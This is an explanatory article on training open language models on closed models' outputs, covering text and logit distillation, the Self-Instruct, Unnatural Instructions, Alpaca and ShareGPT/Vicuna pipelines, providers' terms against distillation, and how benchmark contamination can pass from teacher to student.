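# Distilling closed chat models into open ones with generated instruction data, and the contamination this can carry

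## What it means to distil a closed chat model

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Since late 2022, developers of open language models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, have used commercial systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT as teachers. These teachers are closed models. Anyone can query them through a website or a programming interface (an API), but the companies keep the weights and training data private. A student can gain real abilities from such a teacher, but it can also pick up traces of test questions from the teacher's training data, and its test scores then overstate what it can do.

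### From base model to assistant

Every chat model begins as a base model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of one). Given the line "Explain why the sky is blue", a base model may well continue with five more homework questions, because pages that contain one such line often contain a list of them. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) observed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* that the base versions of GPT-2 and LLaMA, open models from OpenAI and Meta, often failed to follow instructions.

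The usual remedy is instruction tuning, which is further training on instruction data, or pairs of a request and a good response. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but an answer follows each request in this data, so an answer becomes the most likely continuation.

Good pairs were scarce in 2022 because somebody had to think up each request and write a careful answer, and a question about calculus needed somebody who knew calculus. OpenAI hired contractors for this work and did not release most of what they wrote. Researchers elsewhere relied largely on public collections that recast older academic exercises as instructions, and these were repetitive. Gudibande and colleagues compared each query in a dataset with its nearest neighbour in the same dataset, using BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. The average similarity was 61 percent in Super-NaturalInstructions,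 one of the largest such collections, and 8 percent in a mix made largely of ChatGPT conversations that people had put online.

Gudibande and colleagues paid crowd workers about $15 an hour just to compare finished answers. At that wage, 5,000 pairs would cost about $12,500 if each took ten minutes to write. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), a test of defences against distillation, puts the price of a few thousand queries to a commercial model at tens of dollars.

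### Text distillation and logit distillation

Distillation comes in two forms. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues (2015) trained a student model on the teacher's output probabilities, while Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush (2016) trained one on word sequences that the teacher generated. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) traces the two forms to these papers.

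Kim and Rush's version is text distillation. The developer sends a request x to the teacher and stores the answer y, a string of tokens y_1, y_2 and so on. The student then reads the request and predicts the stored answer one token at a time. Training reduces this loss:

```
L_text = − Σ_t log p_student(y_t | x, y_<t)
```

Here y_<t stands for the answer's tokens before position t, and p_student is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. A token to which the student gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss (with natural logarithms), and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so the largest corrections come where the student gave the teacher's token a low probability. The request usually adds nothing to the loss. Gudibande and colleagues, for example, inserted markers where each query and each reply began and computed the loss on the replies alone. This is ordinary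 instruction tuning, except that a model writes the answers instead of a person.

Logit distillation takes its name from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Its loss has two parts:

```
L = (1 − α) · L_hard + α · L_soft
```

L_hard is the loss above, computed against a reference answer in the training data. L_soft measures how far the student's probabilities lie from the teacher's at every position, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

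```
L_soft = Σ_t Σ_v p_teacher(v | x, y_<t) · log [ p_teacher(v | x, y_<t) / p_student(v | x, y_<t) ]
```

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The number α, which Mansurov, Sakip and Aji's *Data Laundering* (2024) describes as a mixing ratio, lies between 0 and 1. The student learns only from the teacher's probabilities when α = 1, and not at all from them when α = 0. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues used α = 1 in one set of experiments, limited to the teacher's 1,000 highest-scoring tokens. Many versions also divide the logits by a "temperature" above 1 before comparing them, which flattens both distributions and gives unlikely tokens more weight.

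Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.90, "Sydney" 0.08 and everything else 0.02, while the student gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. In text distillation, the teacher most likely writes "Canberra". The student's loss on that token is then 0.69, and it keeps falling until the student puts all its probability there. L_soft starts at 0.37 and reaches zero only when the student reproduces all three of the teacher's probabilities, including the 0.08 for Sydney. With many sampled answers to the same request, both methods would train the student towards the same probabilities, because the average of L_text over the teacher's samples equals the average of L_soft plus a constant. But an instruction dataset typically holds only one answer per request.

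Text distillation is usually the only way to distil a closed model. Gudibande and colleagues write that users can send any input but cannot see the next-token probabilities, the architecture or the training data. Some commercial interfaces have returned probabilities, but only for a handful of the most likely tokens. The KL divergence also compares probabilities token by token. *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (2024) points out that this requires the teacher and student to have the same vocabulary, which models from different developers seldom do. Text distillation avoids both problems, because it doesn't need the teacher's probabilities and the student can split the text into its own tokens.

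*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore treats logit methods as infeasible for teachers such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and *SODA* (2026) describes training on the teacher's text as the dominant approach. Newer techniques add a second network that scores the student's own answers against the teacher's, but they too need only text from the teacher. The literature uses the term "black-box" inconsistently. It usually means that the developer sees only text, so *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) classes methods that use logits as "white-box", but *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* applies "black-box" to methods that use the teacher's output logits.

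The content of the training text makes a large difference. Jiang trained students on a teacher's answers with and without the written-out reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the student trained with the reasoning scored 67.8 percent, and the student trained on final answers alone scored 31.4 percent.

### Imitating one task or all of them

Gudibande and colleagues distinguish two kinds of imitation. Local imitation copies the teacher on a single task, such as judging the sentiment of tweets or answering questions about people and places in Wikipedia. Broad imitation tries to copy the teacher across everything it does. This requires an extremely varied set of requests, and the student must also generalise as the teacher would to requests outside that set. Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford model trained on data from a method called Self-Instruct, was an attempt at broad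 imitation, and early reports of near parity with ChatGPT were about models like it.

A gain on one benchmark is weak evidence that a student has come to resemble its teacher in general. For example, training on a few thousand algebra solutions written by the teacher can raise a student's algebra score without changing its knowledge of history.

### Why developers do it, and what the providers' terms forbid

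Much distillation is uncontroversial. AI companies routinely turn their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reasoning data from its R1 model to train small models from the Qwen and Llama families. Disputes begin when the teacher model belongs to someone else. Gudibande and colleagues list those who might want to distil such a model, including academics who want a capable model for research, companies that want to launch a competing service, and malicious users. Distillation appeals to all of them because the model's owner has already done the expensive work.

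The scale of distillation has grown greatly since Alpaca. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new countermeasures had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories it accused.

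Providers' terms commonly forbid the practice. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, and its *Europe Terms of Use* both prohibit using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", although the *Terms of Use* give users ownership of that output. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, as worded in April 2025, barred developers from using the service to build models that compete with it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) go further and rule out developing competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* says that customers need written permission to train AI models with its services, and describes such limits as standard across the industry. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen,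 2026), an article for a German AI news site, reports that Anthropic's Usage Policy mentions "model distillation" by name.

The bans are hard to enforce because, as Jiang notes, a query meant for distillation looks to the provider like any other query. Cornelißen describes an anonymous post from November 2026 by someone who said that Anthropic had accused their firm of distilling Claude, and who guessed that the firm's automated regression tests had prompted the accusation. Nobody has confirmed the story. Klaassen (2026) criticises the bans in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, objecting that the US government defends training on copyrighted writing as fair use while it condemns Chinese laboratories for training on American models' outputs.

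A developer who has broken the teacher's terms of use has good reason not to name the teacher. Outsiders then cannot investigate what the teacher was trained on, which makes the student's scores harder to interpret.

### Benchmarks and contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare models. Seven of them recur in the research on distillation and contamination:

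- **Super-NaturalInstructions**: more than 1,600 language tasks, each with a human-written instruction. Researchers test a model on tasks that they kept out of its training.
- **MMLU**: about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional law and medicine.
- **HumanEval**: 164 Python problems. The model receives the opening line and description of a function and must write code that passes a set of tests.
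- **GSM8K**: about 8,500 grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps.
- **MATH**: 12,500 competition mathematics problems, from which MATH-500 takes 500.
- **ARC-Challenge**: grade-school science questions, multiple choice, that simple search and word-association programs got wrong.
- **GPQA**: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not give the answer away.

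The multiple-choice tests nearly always offer four options, so guessing at random scores about 25 percent. A score of 27 percent on GPQA is therefore very little evidence that a small model can answer the questions.

Contamination is the presence of test questions, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. A benchmark is a sample, so a score on 164 Python problems matters as an estimate of how the model would do on problems outside the test. That estimate becomes unreliable when the model can recall answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model can solve a share a of such questions without having seen them, and that a share c of the test has leaked and the model recalls all of it. Its expected score is then c + (1 − c)·a. If a fifth of the test has leaked, a model that can solve 50 percent of unseen questions has an expected score of 60 percent. A weaker model that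 can solve 40 percent has an expected score of 52 percent, which puts it ahead of a clean model that can solve 50 percent.

Training for a benchmark is not always contamination. Several benchmarks come with a separate training portion, and a model that trains on it and improves on the test portion may have learned the task. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues therefore treat a student's gain as inherited contamination if the teacher trained on the test items, and as inherited knowledge of the task if the teacher trained only on the training portion. This distinction is harder to enforce in practice, because developers commonly search their training data for text that matches the test, and, as the same researchers note, this misses paraphrased questions.

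Contamination is harder to detect when the teacher is closed, because the student's developer can search the student's training data but not the teacher's. If the teacher was trained on the test questions, its answers may pass information about them to the student. This is called inherited contamination, and the student's developer may not know it happened.

Suppose a student model scores ten points higher on GSM8K than the base model it started from. It may have learned to reason through word problems from the teacher's worked solutions. It may already have been able to do the arithmetic, and learned only to put its final answer where the marking program checks for it. Or the teacher may have generated reworded GSM8K questions, which the student then memorized. The score alone can't distinguish between these causes.

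## Generating instruction data from a few written examples

A base model given a numbered list of eight tasks followed by "Task 9:" will most likely write a ninth task. In December 2022 two research groups separately used this behaviour to make instruction data from a small number of seed examples, which are human-written examples of what the model should produce. A University of Washington group used 175 of them in a method called Self-Instruct, and researchers at Tel Aviv University and Meta used 15 to build a dataset called Unnatural Instructions. In March 2023 a Stanford group simplified Self-Instruct and trained an open model, Alpaca, on the resulting data.

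### Self-Instruct

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters available through OpenAI's API. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks without consulting existing datasets. Each task had an instruction, an input (possibly empty) and the correct output. GPT-3 then added new tasks to this pool.

To get new instructions, the program drew eight from the pool, six written by people and two written earlier by GPT-3. It listed them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks", and GPT-3 continued the list from number nine. A stop setting ended the reply when it reached number 16, so one request could yield at most seven new instructions. Wang and colleagues give this example from the finished data: "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels."

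Next, the model was asked to decide whether the new instruction was a classification task, meaning one whose answer comes from a short list of labels such as "positive" and "negative". The prompt contained 31 seed instructions, 12 marked as classification tasks and 19 marked as other tasks, followed by the new instruction. The vowel task has no fixed list of answers, so it does not count as classification.

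GPT-3 then wrote the instances. For most tasks, the prompt contained a series of worked examples, such as sorting a list of numbers or turning down a job offer by email, and GPT-3 wrote an input and then the output. For the vowel task, it wrote the input `Word = "hello"` and the correct output, "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2".

Writing the input first worked badly for classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote a correct sentence, so most instances had the same label. For classification, the researchers therefore had GPT-3 write the possible labels first and then an input to fit each one.

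Last, the program filtered out instructions that were very short or very long, and those with words such as "image" or "graph", which suggested tasks a text model could not do. It also dropped duplicate instances, instances with the same input but different outputs, and outputs that only repeated the input. To keep the pool varied, it added a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction in the pool was below 0.7.

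Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE-L in *ROUGE* (2004) as a way to compare machine-written summaries with human ones. The measure uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has LCS words, and the two texts have m and n words, then:

```
recall    = LCS / m
precision = LCS / n
ROUGE-L   = 2 · recall · precision / (recall + precision)
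          = 2 · LCS / (m + n)
```

This version gives recall and precision equal weight. Lin compares "police killed the gunman" with "police kill the gunman". Three of the four words match in order, so the score is 0.75. "The gunman kill police" has only two matching words in order and scores 0.5.

The vowel instruction has 12 words. A near-copy that replaced "vowels" with "consonants" would match 11 of them in order and score 0.92, so the filter would reject it. But "Count how many letters and vowels this word has" describes the same task, and only "and" and "vowels" match in order, so it scores 0.19 and would pass. Missing such duplicates does little harm when a filter is meant only to keep a dataset varied.

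To make a training pair, the researchers joined the instruction and the input into a prompt and used the output as the target. For the vowel task, one version looks like this:

```
Prompt:   Task: Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels.
          Word = "hello"
          Output:
Target:   Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2
```

The training examples varied in layout, and some left out "Task:" or "Output:", so that the model would handle different formats. The loss covered only the target.

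### The quality of the data, and GPT-3's gain from it

The process cost about $600 in API fees and produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. The outputs averaged 19 words. One researcher checked one instance for each of 200 randomly chosen instructions. The instruction described a valid task in 92 percent of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79 percent, and the output was acceptable in 58 percent. All three were right in 54 percent. In one failure, GPT-3 answered the question "What is your salary?" with a few lines of Python.

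Wang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on this data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for $338. They tested it on 119 Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks, with 100 questions per task. Scores are the average ROUGE-L overlap between the model's answers and reference answers, multiplied by 100. GPT-3 scored 6.8 before fine-tuning and 39.9 afterwards. Text-davinci-001, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had instruction-tuned on private user data and human annotations, scored 40.8. GPT-3 trained on the benchmark's own human-written training tasks scored 49.5, and adding the Self-Instruct data raised that to 51.6.

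Part of the 33-point gain probably came from learning when to stop. Before training, GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and did not end its answers. ROUGE-L penalises extra words heavily. A correct one-word answer scores 1, but only 2 · 1 / (1 + 51) = 0.04 if 50 more words follow it. The score on this benchmark also levelled off after only a few hundred generated instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest this happened because their data differed from the benchmark's academic tasks. It may also be that most of the gain came from learning a format, which takes few examples.

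The researchers also wrote 252 new instructions for practical matters such as email, social media and programming. Two of the researchers rated the models' answers without knowing which model had written each one. If answers with minor errors count as acceptable, the trained GPT-3 came within 5 percent of text-davinci-001. On this test, performance kept improving up to about 16,000 training instructions, so the larger dataset did have some value beyond the first few hundred examples.

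Self-Instruct used GPT-3 as both teacher and student, and Wang and colleagues describe the method as distilling a model's knowledge into itself. The trained model remained on OpenAI's servers, so this was not yet distillation into an open model.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary distillation, the researchers kept the generated instructions and inputs but had a stronger OpenAI model write new outputs for all of them. GPT-3 trained on the new outputs did 10 percent better in the human ratings than GPT-3 trained on its own outputs.

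### Unnatural Instructions

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2023) started with a stronger teacher, text-davinci-002, which was a later instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The student was T5-LM, an open base model from Google with 11 billion parameters, so this was text distillation from a closed model into an open one.

The researchers took the 15 seed examples from the training portion of Super-NaturalInstructions and arranged them in five prompts of three examples each. Each example had an instruction, an input and a "constraints" field, which gave the permitted form of the answer, such as "True" or "False". One prompt contained a multiple-choice science question about a bicycle, a negative review to turn into a positive one, and two chat messages to classify as consecutive or not. It ended with "Example 4", and the teacher continued from there. In one continuation,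 the teacher generated a new task, which was to write questions for starting a conversation with someone based on their profile. The profile described Yvonne, a violinist whose favourite composer is Bach.

The teacher generated questions and answers in separate requests with different settings. For questions, it picked each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, excluding only the least likely 1 percent. The same prompt could therefore produce a different question each time, which is how five prompts yielded tens of thousands of examples. For answers, it always picked the most probable next token (greedy decoding), because correctness mattered more than variety.

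Honovich and colleagues' 2022 preprint includes several tests of these choices, each with students trained on 2,000 examples. Students scored 46.9 when the teacher wrote questions and answers separately, and 45.2 when it wrote everything in one randomly sampled pass. Leaving out the constraints field lowered the score from 46.9 to 41.7. The choice of seeds usually made little difference, with four of the five sets giving scores between 46.0 and 46.9, but the other set gave 41.9. Only one of the three examples in that set had constraints, and the teacher largely carried this over, writing 1,376 of its 2,000 questions without any.

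After the program removed incomplete examples, copies of the seeds and exact duplicates, 68,478 core examples remained. The researchers then had a language model reword each instruction in two freer ways. For example, a formal instruction to label a recipe "SAVORY" or "SWEET" became a direct question with the recipe in the middle. Many core examples had the same instruction but different inputs, so the researchers could combine each new wording with every matching input. This brought the total to 240,670 examples.

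The data was about as noisy as Self-Instruct's. Of 200 core examples the researchers checked, 113 (56.5 percent) were correct. Nine had incomprehensible instructions, 35 had inputs that did not fit the task, and 43 had wrong outputs. Some of the faulty examples were still informative. One instruction described the input as a list of countries and capitals, but the input was only a clue about a capital city on two continents. The teacher answered "Istanbul, Turkey", which is not the capital but does lie on two continents.

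The sample was also varied. It contained 117 distinct tasks, and 85 of them appeared only once.

### Generated data against human-written data

Honovich and colleagues trained T5-LM in the same way on 64,000 examples of their data and 64,000 human-written examples, then compared the results on four benchmarks. These were Super-NaturalInstructions; six tasks kept out of the training of an earlier model, T0; BIG-bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks; and LMentry, a set of elementary language exercises. They ran BIG-bench Hard twice, once in its original format and once with each task rewritten as a question with clear instructions.

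| Training data for T5-LM | Super-NaturalInstructions | T0 tasks | BIG-bench Hard, original | BIG-bench Hard, as questions | LMentry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 20.6 |
| 64,000 human-written examples | 54.0 | 44.0 | 10.2 | 29.7 | 34.6 |
| 64,000 generated examples | 51.9 | 45.7 | 16.0 | 29.5 | 42.0 |
| All 240,670, with rewordings | 49.3 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 29.4 | 50.7 |

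The generated data matched or beat the human data on every benchmark except Super-NaturalInstructions, the source of the human data. Honovich and colleagues estimated that a core example cost about 2 cents, compared with at least 50 cents for a human-written one, so 64,000 examples would cost about $1,300 to generate and at least $32,000 to have people write. FLAN-T5 still did better. This version of T5 was trained on a larger human collection, more than 14 million examples built from existing datasets, and scored 39.3 and 40.0 on the two forms of BIG-bench Hard and 52.2 on LMentry.

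The two BIG-bench Hard columns are the most useful for judging what the student learned. In the original format, the score rises from 10.2 with human data to 28.1 with generated data and rewordings. But when the tasks are given as clearly worded questions, all three trained students score between 29.4 and 29.7. The extra data seems to have helped the student work out what to do when given an unfamiliar prompt, without improving its ability to do the tasks themselves.

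Rewording the instructions raised most scores but lowered the one on Super-NaturalInstructions from 51.9 to 49.3. Honovich and colleagues attribute the drop to format. The seeds came from that benchmark's training portion, so the core examples had its exact style, and a student that relied on this style had an advantage on the benchmark's test. The rewordings weakened that advantage. The 51.9 therefore partly reflects familiarity with the benchmark's style, although this is not contamination.

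The teacher is a more serious concern. In their own Super-NaturalInstructions comparison, Wang and colleagues used text-davinci-001 and left out OpenAI's newer models. They explained that OpenAI had trained those on recent user data, which probably included the benchmark's test set. Text-davinci-002, the teacher behind Unnatural Instructions, was one of those newer models. If Wang and colleagues were right, it had been trained on the same test set that was later used to evaluate its student. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened or how much it affected the student's score of 51.9.

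### Swapping the teacher

Honovich and colleagues also tested how much the teacher's questions and answers each contributed. They replaced text-davinci-002 with the original GPT-3, first for the questions alone and then for both questions and answers. Each dataset had 2,000 examples. The scores are averages over three training runs, on validation questions from Super-NaturalInstructions.

| Model that wrote the questions | Model that wrote the answers | Student's score |
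|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 48.7 |
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 4.1 |

The student scored 4.5 points lower when the questions came from a base model, and another 40 points lower when the answers came from it too. A base model could generate usable questions, but the student needed answers from an instruction-tuned teacher.

Honovich and colleagues found that many of GPT-3's answers began with the correct answer and then ran on into repetitions and digressions, so lack of knowledge was not the main reason for this poor result. A student trained on such text learns to ramble too, and ROUGE-L punishes that severely. The student's score of 4.1 is far below the 24.3 that T5-LM achieved with no instruction tuning, although the 24.3 was measured on the test questions and the 4.1 on the validation set. Honovich and colleagues note that cutting the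 answers off automatically might have helped, but they did not try it.

Self-Instruct suggests that a base model's answers are usable if something else determines where they end. GPT-3 wrote all the answers in that experiment, and training on them raised its score to 39.9. The prompts for those answers contained finished examples, and the program stopped GPT-3 as soon as it began a new "Task:" or reached 300 tokens. In the Unnatural Instructions pipeline, the prompt for an answer contained only the new question followed by "Output:". The two experiments used different student models and test questions, so they are only loosely comparable, but much of what text-davinci-002 contributed was probably its tendency to answer the question and then stop.

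OpenAI had taught text-davinci-002 that habit with private data. T5-LM gained some of the benefit of that data through the teacher's answers, although the researchers who trained T5-LM never saw the data.

### Alpaca

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues) combined Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks with a stronger closed teacher, text-davinci-003. The student was LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter base model that Meta had released to researchers a few weeks earlier.

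They also made the pipeline much simpler. According to the notes Stanford published with the code, they dropped the classification step, wrote a new prompt with explicit requirements, and generated one instance per instruction instead of Self-Instruct's several. They also had the teacher write a long list of tasks in each request, which accounted for much of the saving. The Stanford generator script put three randomly chosen seeds at the start of a numbered list, and the teacher continued it with complete examples, each with an instruction, an input and an output. The script stopped the list before number 20, so a request could produce at most 16 new examples. Generated tasks never went back into the prompts, so all 52,000 examples came from prompts whose only examples were human-written seeds.

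Because the teacher wrote instructions and answers in the same pass, it sampled the answers at random too. Honovich and colleagues had found in their preprint that this lowered a student's score by about 1.7 points, a small loss in exchange for a simpler pipeline.

The script's filters resembled Self-Instruct's. It discarded instructions shorter than four words or longer than 150, those that mentioned things like images, files or music, and those whose ROUGE-L similarity to a seed or an earlier instruction was above 0.7. It also removed instructions that began with "Write a program", because the teacher often added those words to ordinary tasks, which left it unclear whether to write code or just give the result. None of the filters checked whether an answer was right. One published example is about cellular respiration in plants, but its answer begins by describing photosynthesis.

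Generating the data cost less than $500. Training took three hours on eight high-end graphics processors and cost under $100. The researchers put every example into a fixed template, which introduced the instruction, gave the input if there was one, and ended with a heading for the response.

To test Alpaca, the five student authors compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 on the practical instructions that Wang and colleagues had written, without knowing which model had produced which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. This near-tie surprised the researchers and did a great deal to make the method famous, but it is weak evidence that the two models were equally capable:

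- The two counts add up to 179, although the instruction set has 252 items, and the announcement does not account for the difference. With 179 comparisons, the 95 percent confidence interval for Alpaca's win rate runs from about 43 to 58 percent.
- The Stanford model card notes that the group trained only one model of each size, so nobody knew how much the result would vary from one training run to the next.
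- The same research group had written both the test instructions and the seeds behind Alpaca's training data. Wang and colleagues measured an average ROUGE-L similarity of 0.34 between each seed and its closest match in this test set, against 0.21 for Super-NaturalInstructions. That is not high, but the test did favour the kinds of request that Alpaca had practised.
- The judges compared single answers to single requests, and a fluent answer can win such a comparison even if it contains a factual mistake.

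Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluation was limited in scale and diversity, and reported that Alpaca seemed prone to making things up, even compared with its teacher, text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it was only until 1974. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which the researchers attributed to the teacher's short answers.

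The group restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, OpenAI's terms barred competing models, and the researchers had not built adequate safety measures. They published the data and code at once, but held back the model's weights while they sought guidance from Meta. They also opened a public demo and later closed it, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". Closing it did little to limit the method's spread, since anyone with the data, a copy of LLaMA and about $100 could train a similar model.

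### The three recipes compared

| | Self-Instruct | Unnatural Instructions | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written seeds | 175 | 15 | 175 |
| Examples shown per prompt | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Teacher | GPT-3 (base model) | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
| Questions and answers | Separate requests | Separate requests | One request |
| Size of dataset | 82,439 | 68,478 core, 240,670 with rewordings | 52,000 |
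| Fully correct, in a sample of 200 | 54% | 56.5% | Not reported |
| Student | GPT-3 | T5-LM, 11 billion parameters | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters |
| Cost of generating the data | About $600 | About 2 cents per core example | Under $500 |

These pipelines compare new examples with the seeds or with one another, but none of them compares the generated questions with benchmark questions. Wang and colleagues measured how close their seeds were to the test instructions, but that is weak evidence about the 52,445 instructions that GPT-3 wrote afterwards. A teacher that has memorised a benchmark could reproduce one of its questions, and the question would pass every filter as long as it was new to the dataset. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming examples made with Alpaca's method, did turn out to contain reworded HumanEval problems.

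There is only limited evidence that makers of open datasets still follow the full recipe in 2025 and 2026. In February 2025, *Stanford Alpaca Regenerate* (minpeter, 2025) updated the Stanford code for current software and left most of the data generation unchanged. The dataset's name suggests that the teacher was Meta's open Llama 3.3. The project was tiny, with one star on GitHub, and shows only that the method still works with a newer model.

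The original *Alpaca* data has lasted better. An undated catalogue entry lists 83,636 downloads and ten papers that use it. The data's licence still forbids commercial use.

Developers still train student models on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek, for example, used R1's reasoning data to train small models. The teacher can write the questions too, but they can also come from existing problem sets or from real users, as in the ShareGPT collections of ChatGPT conversations that appeared soon after Alpaca.

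## Building training data from users' conversations and teachers' explanations

Developers can also take requests from conversations that users have published. ChatGPT's users began publishing theirs within days of its release on 30 November 2022, and each conversation paired real requests with the teacher's answers. In March and April 2023, research groups trained open models on tens of thousands of these conversations. Other groups started with Alpaca's generated requests and had a closed model write better answers or make the requests harder.

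### ShareGPT

ShareGPT was a free browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a public web page. Two developers, Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston, released it in early December 2022, when people were sharing conversations as screenshots. Clicking its "share" button produced a link to a copy of the conversation. *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*, a news article from that month, reported more than 4,500 uses in the first few days. Popular pages included a Harry Potter text game and a request to explain the meaning of life in five paragraphs.

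ShareGPT also had an API that let programs read conversations from its database and add new ones, so conversations were easy to collect in large numbers. The *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K* describes one such collection, which started with about 52,000 conversations and later grew to 90,000. An anonymous user of the forum 4chan "allegedly" scraped them.

Collection through the API lasted only a few months. The card describes the API as already shut down, and Morgen0052's list *Dataset for GPT* dates the original collection's last change to 2 April 2023, so the API had probably closed by then. According to the project's final notice, copied on the software index ecosyste.ms, maintenance had ended as of 2024 and API access had stopped.

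The people who used the data disagreed about its legal status. The dataset card argues that OpenAI's terms do not bind anyone who downloads the conversations, because that person never used OpenAI's service. The developers of Koala and Vicuna, two models trained on ShareGPT data, were more cautious and limited their public demos to non-commercial use, citing OpenAI's terms as one reason.

### From web pages to training examples

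LMSYS, a research group with members at UC Berkeley and other universities, built the chat model Vicuna-13B from Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA base model. *Vicuna* (2023) describes training the model on about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations.

The raw text needed cleaning first. ShareGPT stored ChatGPT's answers as HTML, and a student trained on that would learn to write HTML tags in its answers. LMSYS converted the answers to markdown, which marks headings, lists and code with plain characters. Its published cleaning script also deletes leftovers from the ChatGPT page, such as the words "Copy code" from a button, and drops a final request that has no answer. It discards every conversation that mentions "OpenAI" or "ChatGPT", presumably to keep the student from introducing itself as ChatGPT, and this also removes the most obvious evidence that ChatGPT was the teacher.

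Duplicates were common, perhaps because people copied popular prompts from one another. LMSYS's script treats two conversations as duplicates only if both the first request and the first answer match exactly, so if two users asked the same question and got differently worded answers, both conversations stay in the data. Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *Koala*, used a stricter test that compared only the requests. They also removed conversations that were not in English, and the two steps cut about 60,000 conversations to 30,000. Gudibande and colleagues applied the same steps to a larger collection and went from about 90,000 conversations to 50,000. They still found many multilingual conversations in what remained, because their language detector was imperfect. LMSYS's announcement does not mention a language filter, although its code includes an optional one.

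Long conversations then had to fit within the amount of text the student could process at once. LMSYS raised this limit from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048 and split longer conversations into pieces. A later piece can start mid-discussion, with a request like "make it shorter" that refers to text in an earlier piece.

The last step was to decide which tokens the student should learn to predict. Alpaca's examples had one request and one answer, but a ShareGPT conversation could have many of each. LMSYS computed the loss on all of the chatbot's turns and none of the user's. If a user writes a 20-token question, receives a 100-token answer, writes a 10-token follow-up and receives a 150-token answer, the loss covers 250 of the 280 tokens. The student learns to predict the second answer from both questions and the first answer, so it is trained to follow a conversation.

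If the loss excludes the user's tokens, the student isn't trained to generate them. But as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains, the student still uses the prompt to predict the response, and training still adjusts how it processes the prompt.

Training took one day on eight high-end graphics processors and cost about $300. LMSYS reduced the cost from around $1,000 at normal prices by renting spare cloud machines, which the provider could take back at any moment, and using software that resumed training when this happened. Unlike Alpaca's data, the conversations involved no API fees. LMSYS announced that the chatbot had "90%" of ChatGPT's quality, based on a test it called non-scientific.

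The group soon expanded its data to 125,000 conversations, which it split into 257,000 pieces, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). This version contained 370 million tokens, against 4.4 million in Alpaca's data. The average response had 373 tokens, against Alpaca's 65, and the average piece had 2.9 exchanges. These averages imply that ChatGPT wrote about three quarters of the tokens.

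Collected conversations also contain the kinds of requests that real users make. Geng and colleagues asked about 100 crowd workers to compare Koala with Alpaca on 180 real queries that people had posted online. The workers preferred Koala in nearly half the cases and rated it at least as good in 70 percent. The two models did about equally well on queries like those in Alpaca's training data. Geng and colleagues point out that the real queries resembled Koala's training data, so its advantage is unsurprising. They argue that such queries are closer to what an assistant will face in use.

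### What is unknown about shared conversations

ShareGPT's users were not a random sample of ChatGPT's users. The site invited people to share their "wildest" conversations, so a routine request to fix a spreadsheet formula was less likely to end up there than a strange or impressive exchange. The dataset card's example record doesn't identify who made the request or why. ChatGPT may not have written every answer, because the API also accepted new conversations from outside programs.

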